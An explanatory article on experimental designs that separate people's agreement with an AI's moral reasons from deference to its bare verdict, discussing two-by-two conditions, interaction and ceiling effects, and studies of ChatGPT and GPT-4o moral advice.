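# Reasons-only and verdict-only conditions: telling argument from deference when people agree with an AI's moral verdict

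## Agreeing with an AI's reasons and agreeing with its verdict

Some experiments on moral advice from artificial intelligence use reasons-only and verdict-only conditions. In the reasons-only condition, participants see the considerations an AI offers on a moral question but not its conclusion. In the verdict-only condition, they see only the conclusion. Comparing the two groups' answers helps researchers tell whether people who agree with the AI have weighed its argument or deferred to its verdict.

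Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a stranger online would pay $300. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants in the UK this dilemma with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o, a large language model. Some participants read advice to favour the uncle, on the grounds that keeping the promise builds trust and his gratitude will be worth more than the money. Others read advice to favour the stranger, on the grounds that the extra $100 could pay for education or a better machine and the uncle will probably understand.

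Suppose Ruth and Tom both lean towards the $300 and read the advice that favours the uncle. Ruth had been thinking about the price. The point about trust makes her notice that her uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop, and she decides that she owes him the sale. Tom skims the paragraph, sees which option the AI favours, and supposes it is probably right. Landes and colleagues had participants answer on a slider running from one option to the other, and Ruth and Tom could choose the same position on it.

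### Agreement where there is no answer key

The difference between Ruth and Tom matters more for a moral question than it would for a question such as what tax the seller owes on the laptop. Somebody could look up the tax and score the AI against it, whatever its users thought, but nobody can look up the answer to a moral question in this way. The philosopher Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, points out that checking anyone's track record requires some way of knowing the truth apart from that person's own testimony. For a moral adviser, the nearest thing most researchers have is other people's judgment, so they end up treating people's agreement or approval as evidence that the AI judged well.

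Researchers do treat approval of an AI's moral advice as evidence of its expertise. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, reported in Scientific American, 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Dillion and colleagues concluded that language models have in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. In a companion study, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, evaluators also agreed with the model's assessments more often than with those of other people. Deference need not explain either result, since a habit of going along with confident advice would have helped Appiah too. But inferring expertise from approval assumes that the evaluators approved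 because the advice was good by their own standards, and a rating cannot show that.

Some invented numbers make the trouble plain. Take 100 people facing the laptop case. Forty would keep the promise whatever an AI told them, 30 would sell to the stranger whatever it told them, and the remaining 30 go along with whichever conclusion appears on the screen. If the AI recommends the uncle, 70 people agree with it. If it recommends the stranger, 60 do. Either way a researcher can report that a clear majority sided with the AI, and in neither case do the 30 followers tell anyone whether it was right. Their agreement is a copy of the thing it is supposed to check. Worsnip makes the same point about experts: one who merely repeats another adds no weight to the other's opinion. (Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle holds in general.)

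### Verdicts and reasons

The AI's verdict is its conclusion on the moral question, here "keep the promise" or "sell to the stranger". Its reasons are the considerations it offers that bear on the question, apart from that conclusion, here the uncle's trust and what one could do with $100. A chatbot normally gives the two together, and they are easy to treat as one thing.

A person can agree with an AI's verdict but not its reasons, or with its reasons but not its verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser can recommend family time because being present is how people care for each other, or because refusing now leaves the parent free to take a bigger offer later. An adviser who values care for the family can also recommend the promotion, since the money will support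 them. Park and colleagues wrote replies with mismatched values and recommendations like these for eight everyday dilemmas, and annotators confirmed that readers could identify both the recommendation and the value behind it. 121 participants then chose among three AI advisers. One matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons, one in the decision only, and one in the reasons only. When participants were asked to pick an adviser to consult, they most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, which received 40% of selections.

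That result needs care because Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from a values questionnaire, not from what the participant would have done in the dilemma. An adviser classed as giving the "wrong" decision may sometimes have recommended what the participant wanted. Still, the preference is hard to explain unless people can respond to an adviser's reasons separately from its verdict.

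The same gap appears when people and models judge independently. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and language models label 500 short moral scenarios and, for many of them, pick the principles behind the label from a fixed list that included harm, promise-keeping and gratitude. The three strongest models matched the human majority label on 88 to 89% of items, but the choices of principles overlapped much less. On everyday right-and-wrong cases, the overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means nothing in common. The overlap between two people was only 0.42. Much of the divergence therefore arises because people themselves reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the models add a modest amount to it. For research on advice, this means that a matching verdict is poor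 evidence of matching reasons, even when nobody has influenced anybody.

### Deference, whole and partial

To defer, as Tom does, is to give considerable weight to the fact that a source said something, apart from one's own assessment of its reasons. Landes and colleagues take this sense of the word from *Authority or Autonomy?* (Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano, 2025), a review of the philosophy and psychology of trusting experts.

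Under this definition, whether a person has deferred depends on what their belief is based on, which may differ from what prompted it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and asks what would be wrong with relying on it, though it is disputed whether anything would be. On Howell's account, a person who asks for advice, sees the reason behind it and from then on holds the belief for that reason has not deferred, even though someone else's word prompted the belief. So if Ruth had seen the verdict first, been puzzled by it, and only then thought of her uncle's position, she still would not have deferred.

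Deference also comes in degrees. Worsnip reports that some philosophers think laypeople should defer completely to experts, setting aside their own judgment and believing what the experts say. Most deference is milder. Landes and colleagues call deference partial when the source's word is one reason for a belief alongside others. In their example, a friend advises against buying an expensive mountain bike for a flat, paved commute. The person advised may change their mind partly because the bike would be slow and uncomfortable and partly because they trust the friend. A third reader of the laptop advice might likewise be persuaded partly by the thought of the uncle's trust and partly by the AI's endorsement.

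Two mixtures of reasoning and deference matter for study design. In the first, a person already has all the considerations and defers only on how they balance. Howell describes someone who consults a priest as a "moral calculator" to tally values that the person already holds. A seller who knows that promises matter and that $100 is useful may want the same from an AI, and a list of reasons will tell them nothing new. In the second, a person weighs a reason for themselves but takes the facts in it on trust. "The uncle will probably understand" is a prediction, and an AI that has never met him is in no position to make it. A reader who accepts the prediction and then reasons carefully from it has deferred about a fact but not about the moral question. Howell finds this kind of deference much less troubling.

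Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann separated two routes by which people change their attitudes. People on the central route think about the merits of the issue, while people on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as the standing of the source, and infer something like "If an expert says it, it must be true". Petty and colleagues showed 160 students an advertisement for a disposable razor, varying whether its arguments were strong or weak and whether its endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who expected to choose a razor to take home, and the celebrity endorsements made more difference to students who did not.

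Ruth took the central route, then, and Tom the peripheral one. But readers don't always treat the reasons in a text as arguments and its source as a cue. In an earlier study of a shampoo advertisement, the endorsers' good looks swayed even the students who had a stake in the product. Petty and colleagues later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as an argument for the shampoo. The reverse can happen with moral advice. As Landes and colleagues note, a fluent paragraph of reasons can work as a cue. The reader doesn't weigh the considerations, but their presence suggests that the adviser has done so, and the reader defers. A reader who defers in this way has still read the reasons and could even repeat them.

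### Why asking people does not settle it

An experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) shows why a researcher should not rely on Ruth's and Tom's own answers to tell the two apart, though asking them would be the simplest method.

Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answer varied with the wording of the question. They kept three replies that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it. Each participant read one of the six, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can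 stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Participants then gave their own judgment.

Participants were randomly assigned to read different replies, so the groups should have had a similar spread of opinions beforehand. Their judgments nevertheless followed the advice in both dilemmas and under both labels. In the bridge dilemma, where most people ordinarily refuse to push, the advice reversed the majority.

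Krügel and colleagues also asked whether participants would have judged the same without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure alone proves little, because many of them may have been correct. But if participants could subtract the influence of the advice, the judgments they thought they would have made without it would have been similar whichever reply they had read. These imagined judgments differed by reply in all four combinations of dilemma and source, and in three of the four the gap was at least as large as in the actual judgments. Only 67% of participants thought that the others would have judged the same without the advice.

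This evidence has a weakness. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source. If people who agreed with the advice were also better at remembering it, these exclusions would have left each group with a larger share of people who already leaned towards the advice they received. Both the apparent influence of the advice and people's apparent lack of self-knowledge would then be too large. Selective memory is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given how far opinion moved on the bridge dilemma, but a new study should avoid excluding people based on questions they answer after the advice.

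Landes and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a later experiment. Participants said that advice with good reasons had made them rethink more, but it moved them no further than advice without any. When Tom is asked why he changed his mind, he has a paragraph of respectable reasons in front of him and a strong incentive to cite one. Without lying, he may be giving the best case for the view he now holds rather than describing how he came to hold it.

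In the study by Krügel and colleagues, every reply that participants read contained both a verdict and an argument for it. Participants' judgments shifted, but either part could have caused the shift, and no improvement in the questionnaire would settle the question. Later researchers have begun to vary the parts. For example, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared bare AI answers with answers plus a sentence or two of justification. Fully separating the effects of verdict and argument takes four conditions, with participants assigned at random, so that researchers can compare groups instead of relying on participants' accounts of their own thinking.

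- In the unaided condition, participants judge the laptop case with nothing from the AI.
- In the reasons-only condition, they see the considerations the AI offers, such as the uncle's trust and the use of the extra money, but not which option it chose.
- In the verdict-only condition, they see that the AI recommends keeping the promise, and nothing about why.
- In the combined condition, they see both the reasons and the verdict, which is how a chatbot's answer ordinarily arrives.

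## The four conditions and what each comparison measures

The four conditions form a two-by-two design that varies whether participants see the AI's reasons and whether they see its verdict. In the table, N, R, V and B stand for the percentage of participants who agree with the AI in each condition.

| | Verdict withheld | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons withheld | N (unaided) | V (verdict-only) |
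| Reasons shown | R (reasons-only) | B (combined) |

Park and colleagues also crossed verdicts with reasons, but they varied which of each an adviser gave and never left either out.

Participants in the left-hand column don't know what the AI concluded, so "agreeing" with it means only that they give the same answer. If the AI recommended the uncle, anyone who says the seller should keep the promise agrees with it, whatever they have read. On a slider like the one Landes and colleagues used, a researcher can count everyone on the uncle's side of the midpoint as agreeing.

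Five comparisons between the groups matter. People are randomly assigned what to read, so the difference between two groups' percentages estimates the effect of whatever only one group saw.

- R − N: do the reasons move people who have not seen the verdict?
- V − N: does the bare verdict move people?
- B − R: does the verdict move people who already have the reasons?
- B − V: do the reasons move people who already have the verdict?
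- B − R − V + N, the interaction: do the reasons and the verdict together move people by more or less than the sum of their separate effects?

The interaction can be written as (B − V) − (R − N), which is the effect of the reasons when the verdict is present minus their effect when it is absent. It also equals (B − R) − (V − N), which is the effect of the verdict with the reasons minus its effect without them. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. If it is negative, each has a smaller effect when the other is present, and if it is positive, each has a larger one.

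Both R − N and B − V can be called "the effect of the reasons", but they can differ greatly. A researcher who reports that effect has to specify which one they measured.

### Four invented results

Suppose four studies, each large enough for chance to be no worry, produce these percentages.

| Result | N | R | V | B | R − N | V − N | B − R | B − V | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
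| The verdict does the work | 40 | 45 | 65 | 66 | 5 | 25 | 21 | 1 | −4 |
| Either suffices | 40 | 65 | 65 | 66 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 | −24 |
| The reasons do the work | 40 | 62 | 45 | 64 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 19 | −3 |
| Both are needed | 40 | 42 | 43 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 23 | 22 | +20 |

In every row, a full chatbot answer raises agreement from 40% to about 65%, so comparing only N and B would not distinguish the four rows.

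When the verdict causes the agreement, people follow it with or without an argument, and the argument alone barely moves them. When people are persuaded by the reasons, those who see only the considerations move almost as far as those who also see the verdict, while a bare "keep the promise" leaves most people's views unchanged. In both cases the interaction is small, so the reasons have about the same measured effect whether the verdict is present or absent.

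In the other two rows, the split depends on whether we imagine adding the reasons or the verdict first. When either suffices, N and B differ by 26 points, and whichever is added first accounts for 25 of them, leaving 1 for the other. Neither order is the right one, so the question "what share of the agreement was due to the reasons?" has no answer here. When both are needed, whichever is added first accounts for almost none of the difference, and whichever is added second accounts for nearly all of it.

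Agreement is verdict-dependent when it is common once people see the verdict but no more common with the reasons alone than with no help. It can take two forms. The "both are needed" row is a fairly clean example, and the "verdict does the work" row comes close, since its R − N gap of 5 points would be hard to tell from zero in most real studies. R − N is small in both rows, but V differs, because the bare verdict is nearly useless in the "both are needed" row and enough in the other.

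### The missing reasons-only condition

The first two rows have the same values for V (65) and B (66). A researcher who runs just the verdict-only and combined conditions will find either way that adding reasons to a verdict raises agreement by one point, and may well conclude that people ignore the AI's arguments. That conclusion is roughly true for the first row but badly wrong for the second, where the arguments alone would have moved people as far as the verdict did.

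A finding that reasons add nothing to a verdict does not show that reasons alone would do nothing, because the verdict may already produce the effect that the reasons would have had by themselves. This limit applies to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), which compared advice with and without an argument but had no reasons-only condition.

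Running only the reasons-only and combined conditions can lead to the opposite error. When either the reasons or the verdict is enough to produce agreement, R is 65 and B is 66, so the verdict seems to add nothing. This doesn't show that participants are weighing arguments rather than deferring, because the same people would have followed a bare verdict just as much.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran all four conditions on political opinions rather than moral advice, in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. According to MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters gave their views on 5 of 24 policy issues after seeing their party leader's position, arguments against that position, both, or neither. The leader's position moved people towards the leader, and the arguments moved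 them away to a similar extent whether or not they knew the leader's position, which amounts to an interaction near zero.

That result may not carry over to an AI's advice. Tappin and colleagues had the leader and the arguments support opposite sides, whereas an AI's verdict and its reasons normally support the same side. If the reasons have already persuaded someone, adding the verdict can't change that person's answer. Even in politics, the effects don't always simply add together. In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues (a negative interaction), but getting people to think harder did not.

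Researchers can also use the same four conditions to measure something other than agreement. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked participants in Germany to estimate how likely it was that strangers earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's estimate, some saw the evidence for and against, and some saw both. A fifth group could choose when to open the evidence. Kornowicz scored their accuracy, with lower scores being better and 0.25 being the score for always answering "50%". The averages were 0.200 alone, 0.185 with evidence, 0.173 with the estimate and 0.201 with both, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. These scores don't measure agreement, since a participant scores better by ignoring the AI when it is wrong.

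### Why the unaided condition matters

Suppose a researcher skips the unaided condition (N) and reports that 65% of participants agreed with a bare verdict. Some of them would have kept the promise anyway. Without N, the researcher cannot tell these people from those whose answers the AI changed.

People who already agreed with the AI can be most of the sample. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. People's own judgment conflicted with the AI's in only about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. If nobody who agreed at the start later changed sides, people would end up agreeing with the AI in about three-quarters of cases, though the AI would have changed their answer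 in only about one in ten.

R also has to be compared with N. In the first invented result, R is 45% and N is 40%, so the reasons look weak. If N had been 25%, the same R would mean that the reasons had moved people 20 points toward the AI's conclusion. If N had been 60%, it would mean that they had moved people 15 points away from it, as a weak or irritating argument might.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who would take some action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. They leave out everyone else partly to exclude what they call "preaching to the converted". For the verdict-only condition, the rate is (V − N) ÷ (100 − N). In the first invented result, 60 people in 100 disagree with the AI unaided. The verdict alone persuades 25 of those 60, or 42%, and the reasons alone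 persuade 5, or 8%. The formula is correct only if the message never makes anyone switch from agreeing to disagreeing.

Another approach is to ask each participant for a judgment before showing them anything. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment that did this to tell whether the AI's recommendation had changed a decision. The approach works only for people who start out disagreeing with the AI. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to drop it, so a first answer is not a perfect substitute for an unaided group.

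### Ceiling effects

Agreement cannot rise above 100%, so if 85% of people would keep the promise unaided, R − N can be at most 15 points, however good the reasons are. A reader could easily mistake that small gap for a sign of a weak argument. The persuasion rate helps because it divides the gap by the share of people who did not already agree. A rise from 40% to 65% is 25 points and gives a persuasion rate of about 42%, while a rise from 80% to 90% is only 10 points but gives a rate of 50%.

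The ceiling distorts the interaction more. If N is 70% and the reasons and the verdict each raise agreement to 95% on their own, additive effects would put B at 120%. Because B can't exceed 100%, the interaction has to be −20 percentage points or lower, and the researcher will seem to have found that either the reasons or the verdict is enough. On a case that divided people more evenly, the two together might have raised agreement far more than either alone.

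We should expect some negative interaction even well below the ceiling. In the invented result where either suffices, the reasons alone win over 25 of the 60 people who would otherwise disagree, leaving 35. If the verdict worked as well on those 35 as on the original 60, it would win over 42% of them, and B would be about 80. The interaction would then be about −10, even though neither the reasons nor the verdict had interfered with the other. B is only 66 in that result, so the overlap is much greater than this arithmetic alone would produce.

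*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows that an interaction can change sign with the scale. In its simulated example, a mentoring scheme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The reduction is larger for on-site staff in percentage points, but larger for remote staff as a proportion of those who would have quit.

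Moral advice can produce the same reversal. If N is 80, R and V are both 90, and B is 96, the reasons add 10 points by themselves but only 6 on top of the verdict, so the interaction is −4. But the reasons cut the share of people who disagree by half when given alone, from 20% to 10%, and by 60% when added to the verdict, from 10% to 4%. Depending on which measure they use, researchers could report from the same four numbers that the verdict weakens the effect of the reasons or that it strengthens it.

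The large interactions in the table are safer because they have the same sign whether measured in percentage points or as the share of people who disagree that the reasons persuade. When either the reasons or the verdict suffices, the reasons persuade 42% of those who disagree unaided and 3% of those who still disagree after seeing the verdict. When both are needed, they persuade 3% and 39%. It is worth checking any reported interaction on both measures and choosing cases on which unaided opinion is divided.

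Sliders have ceilings too, because a participant already at one end cannot move any further in that direction. Rohrer and Arslan show that ratings bunched at the top of a scale can make an interaction appear where none exists. They recommend a statistical model that treats the highest possible answer as "this high or higher".

### Who changed their mind

A difference of 25 points between N and V could mean that the verdict persuaded 25 people in every 100, or that it persuaded 35 and put off 10 who dislike a machine telling them what is right. Each participant is in only one condition, so nobody can observe what that person would have said in the other. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains that group percentages give only a range for the persuasion rate, with the simple formula at its lower end. With N at 40 and V at 65, the range runs from 42% to 100%.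 At 100%, the verdict wins over all 60 of the people who would have disagreed and loses 35 of the 40 who would have agreed. That is implausible, but the percentages alone do not rule it out.

A small difference can also be misleading. In the first invented result, B − V is 1, which might mean that the reasons affected almost nobody. But the reasons might instead have won over 11 people who distrust bare assertions and lost 10 who had agreed with the verdict until they saw the argument for it.

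We can conclude much more if we assume that neither the reasons nor the verdict ever turns anyone against the AI's conclusion. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* uses the same interaction formula for medical treatments and makes a matching assumption. Under that assumption, a positive result proves that some individuals respond only when given both treatments. In the "both are needed" row, at most 45 people in 100 would agree in the reasons-only condition, the verdict-only condition or both. Since 65 agree in the combined condition, at least 20 must need the reasons and the verdict together. Similar arithmetic shows that when either suffices, at least 24 people in 100 would disagree unaided but would agree if given either the reasons or the verdict alone.

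Without the assumption, even the label "either suffices" can mislead. The reasons-only text might persuade 25 careful readers, and the verdict-only text 25 other people who were in a hurry. If most of the careful readers resisted when they were also told what to conclude, B would still be 66, even though hardly any individual would have been persuaded by each text on its own.

Matching averages can also hide a change in how people judge. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles that asked whether a given theme was present. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's recommendation and people who explored evidence without one. But in every condition that included a recommendation, people said the theme was present on less evidence than those who worked alone. The group with evidence and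 no recommendation showed no significant shift. Benk and Miller could detect the change because the puzzles had right answers, which let them separate false alarms from misses.

### Direct and mediated effects

Survey researchers use a design similar to the two-by-two. Suppose voters like a candidate less after learning the candidate's race. They may be reacting to race itself or using it to guess the candidate's party. To find out, a researcher can tell some respondents the party as well. The effect of race is called the total effect when the party goes unmentioned and the controlled direct effect when respondents are told the party. The total effect minus the controlled direct effect is what Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) call the eliminated effect. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) estimates it for voters' choices between candidates.

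For moral advice, the AI's verdict corresponds to race and its reasons to party. The total effect of the verdict is V − N, and its controlled direct effect is B − R. The eliminated effect is the difference between the two, which equals the interaction with its sign reversed. It is 4 points when the verdict produces the agreement and 24 when either the verdict or the reasons would be enough to produce it.

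One explanation of those 24 points is that the verdict works by prompting people to think of the reasons (a mediated effect). A bare "keep the promise" may set someone thinking about the uncle's trust, as it might have done with Ruth. Reading the reasons first would then leave the verdict little to add. On Howell's account such a person has not deferred, so V − N can overstate deference. The other explanation is that people do defer to a bare verdict, but the reasons also persuade those same people when they read them first. The four percentages cannot show which explanation is right.

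For moral advice, the eliminated effect also assumes that showing people the reasons changes their judgment only through the considerations themselves. This assumption fails if a fluent paragraph also works as a cue. Estimates of the eliminated effect can also be unstable. When *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms* compared its results with two earlier samples, the ordinary effects correlated above 0.90 with the earlier ones, but the eliminated effects correlated at only 0.59 and 0.49. An interaction combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so estimating it takes far more participants than estimating a simple difference.

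People who see only the reasons can also infer the verdict. A participant who reads two sentences about the uncle's trust and none about the extra $100 can guess what the AI recommended, and may go along with that guess. The more the reasons reveal the verdict, the more of R − N can be due to deference.

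## Experiments on moral advice with and without reasons

Three experiments have compared an AI's moral verdict given with reasons to a verdict given without them, so each can estimate B − V, the effect of adding reasons to a verdict. Adding reasons made no detectable difference in two of the experiments and a large difference in the third. None of the three had a reasons-only condition.

### A bare verdict on the footbridge

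Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, report a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants, first described in their 2025 preprint. They ran it in May 2023, using answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Each participant read the bridge dilemma and then advice for or against pushing the stranger. The advice came with or without a short argument and was labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The table gives the percentage of participants in each of the eight groups who then judged that pushing was right.

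| Source on the label | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |

When ChatGPT gave a recommendation without reasons, 77% of people approved of pushing if it advised pushing, and 23% did if it advised against it. Showing comparable people opposite verdicts is called a verdict swap. The 54-point gap means at least 54 in every 100 people would have answered differently if they had read the opposite advice.

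Krügel and colleagues had no unaided condition, so we can't tell how many of those 54 points came from advice for pushing and how many from advice against it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, put the same dilemma to 130 people in Japan before showing them anything from an AI, and only 27% found pushing appropriate. If a similar share of Krügel's participants would have approved of pushing without advice, nearly all of the 54 points came from the advice in favour. The comparison is loose because the Japanese study used a six-point scale and more than half of its participants were 65 or older.

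Adding an argument to the advice did not help. In three of the four comparisons, people followed the advice slightly less often when it included one. The biggest difference was for ChatGPT's advice to push, which 70% of people followed with an argument and 77% without. Of the participants who saw ChatGPT's name on the advice, 332 read an argument and 315 did not. If half of each group got the advice to push, the two percentages are based on about 166 and 158 people. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 166 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 158), or about 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 3. ChatGPT's argument could therefore have put off one person in six, but it is unlikely to have won many people over.

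Averaged across all four comparisons, an argument lowered the share of people who followed the advice by about 3 points. The same arithmetic gives a narrower interval here, from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 1. This is good evidence that B − V was close to zero or below it in this experiment, but it covers only one dilemma and arguments that ChatGPT wrote within weeks of its release.

Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 against 3.29 on average), and the gap was similar for the advisor's advice. This suggests that they noticed the argument, so skipping it can't explain why they were no more likely to follow advice that included one.

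### Dropping people who misremember the advice

As in their 2023 study, Krügel and colleagues kept only participants who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source. This rule carries a further risk in a study that compares advice with and without an argument, because the argument may affect who remembers these details and therefore who stays in the sample.

An invented example shows how dropping people who forget the advice could distort the result. Suppose 200 people read a bare recommendation to push, and 120 (60%) agree with it. Another 200 read the same recommendation with an argument, and 140 (70%) agree, so the argument has raised agreement by 10 points. Now suppose the researcher drops everyone who has forgotten the advice. A single sentence is easy to forget, and 40 of the 80 people who rejected the bare recommendation have forgotten it, though everyone who agreed with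 it remembers. In the other group, the argument made the advice memorable, so nobody is dropped. Agreement is now 75% without the argument (120 of 160) and still 70% with it, so the argument appears to have lowered agreement by 5 points.

We don't know that anything like this happened. Of the participants who remained, 666 had read an argument and 603 had not. If Krügel and colleagues assigned equal numbers to each group, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of uneven forgetting. Even if the remaining groups had been equal in size, they could have lost different kinds of people.

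A subtler problem is that the study excluded participants who could not recall whether the advice came from ChatGPT or a moral advisor. These participants probably gave little weight to the source, so excluding them leaves a sample that over-represents people who care about it. This matters because the study tests whether people follow sources or arguments.

Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing everyone in the group to which they were assigned, whatever they remember, and by checking that people understand the dilemma before any advice appears. They can also report results for only those who remembered, alongside the full results and the number of people excluded from each condition.

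### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they excluded people only for failing an attention check. In their third study, which varied the reasons, they excluded 25 of 688 participants. The two earlier studies showed that people's moral judgments shifted with the advice, and tested whether this was because of who gave it.

In Study 1, 189 people read GPT-4o's advice on six everyday dilemmas, including the sale of the laptop, and judged each one. Half of them believed that the advice came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic on a 100-point slider than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference. People were influenced even by advice they rated poorly, giving the egoistic advice 39 out of 100 for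 quality and the altruistic advice 79. Because the study had no group without advice, and the reasons always came with the verdict, the 13 points measure the effect of swapping one verdict and its reasons for the other.

Study 2 looked for one kind of deference, in which people follow an adviser because it has earned their trust. The 490 participants first judged a dilemma and then questioned "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version poorly. Both versions then gave the same advice on the original dilemma, and participants judged it again.

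The AI's record did not matter. In the regression that Landes and colleagues report, egoistic advice moved people about 18 points towards the egoistic option whether the AI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way if the AI had been useful and 11 if it had been useless. The difference between egoistic and altruistic advice from the useful AI was therefore about 24 points. Based on the 95% interval, a bad record could have reduced that difference by at most about 5 points.

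These shifts are probably larger than those for moral advice in general. Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas in Study 2, the laptop and the sale of a used car, because Study 1 had shown that AI advice could shift people's judgments on them. The advice had a detectable effect on only three of the six dilemmas in Study 1.

If the adviser's record isn't why people follow the advice, they may be following it because of the reasons, or they may be deferring to any advice that looks respectable. Study 3 was meant to test which. All 663 participants got egoistic advice from the useful AdviceAI. One group read the four sentences from the earlier studies, which gave good reasons. A second group read a blunt recommendation to sell the laptop for more money (or its equivalent for the car), followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma that made the text as long as the others. The third group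 read a recommendation with absurd reasons, namely that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels predict the seller will become a legend.

Participants who read the advice without reasons moved 6.9 points towards it, while those who read the absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues report that good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. They give a combined average for those two groups, which fell 8.4 points, from 25.3 to 16.9, on a scale where higher numbers are more altruistic. Since the group without reasons moved 6.9 points, the group with good reasons must have moved about 10.

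So the good reasons seem to have added about 3 points to the 7-point effect of the verdict alone. The difference was not significant, but the published test statistic for the combined shift implies a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between the groups, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. At the top of that range, the reasons would have doubled the effect of the verdict. Landes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, or about 9 points, which is more than the effect of the verdict alone. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the study more sensitive than that, but "just as persuasive" is still too strong a conclusion.

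Participants' own accounts again did not show how the advice had affected them. The three groups responded almost identically when asked whether they would have given the same answer regardless of the AI's advice, although one group had moved about 10 points towards the advice and another 7 points away from it.

### Whether Study 3 shows deference

Landes and colleagues conclude from Study 3 that people were deferring to the AI. They argue that if the reasons had persuaded participants, removing the reasons should have made the advice less persuasive. It did not, so they infer that participants must have been persuaded by the fact that the AI recommended something. This deference has limits, since people stopped deferring when the reasons were obviously nonsense.

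Assuming that the good reasons added nothing, the argument for deference is fairly convincing for the people who read the recommendation and the filler, because their views shifted without any new reason. The recommendation may have prompted some of them to think again and find reasons for themselves, which would not be deference. The filler may even have helped by reminding them that the laptop could fetch $300 online, which is the main reason for selling to the stranger. Still, deference is the simplest explanation of most of that shift.

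The people who read the good reasons were not necessarily deferring too. Study 3 had no reasons-only condition, so it cannot rule out that either the reasons or the verdict would have been enough on its own. Suppose another group had read about the fair market price and the uses of an extra $100, with no recommendation. If they had hardly moved, Landes and colleagues would be right about all of their participants. If they had moved 8 or 9 points, the good reasons might have persuaded the people who read them, while people given only a recommendation deferred to it.

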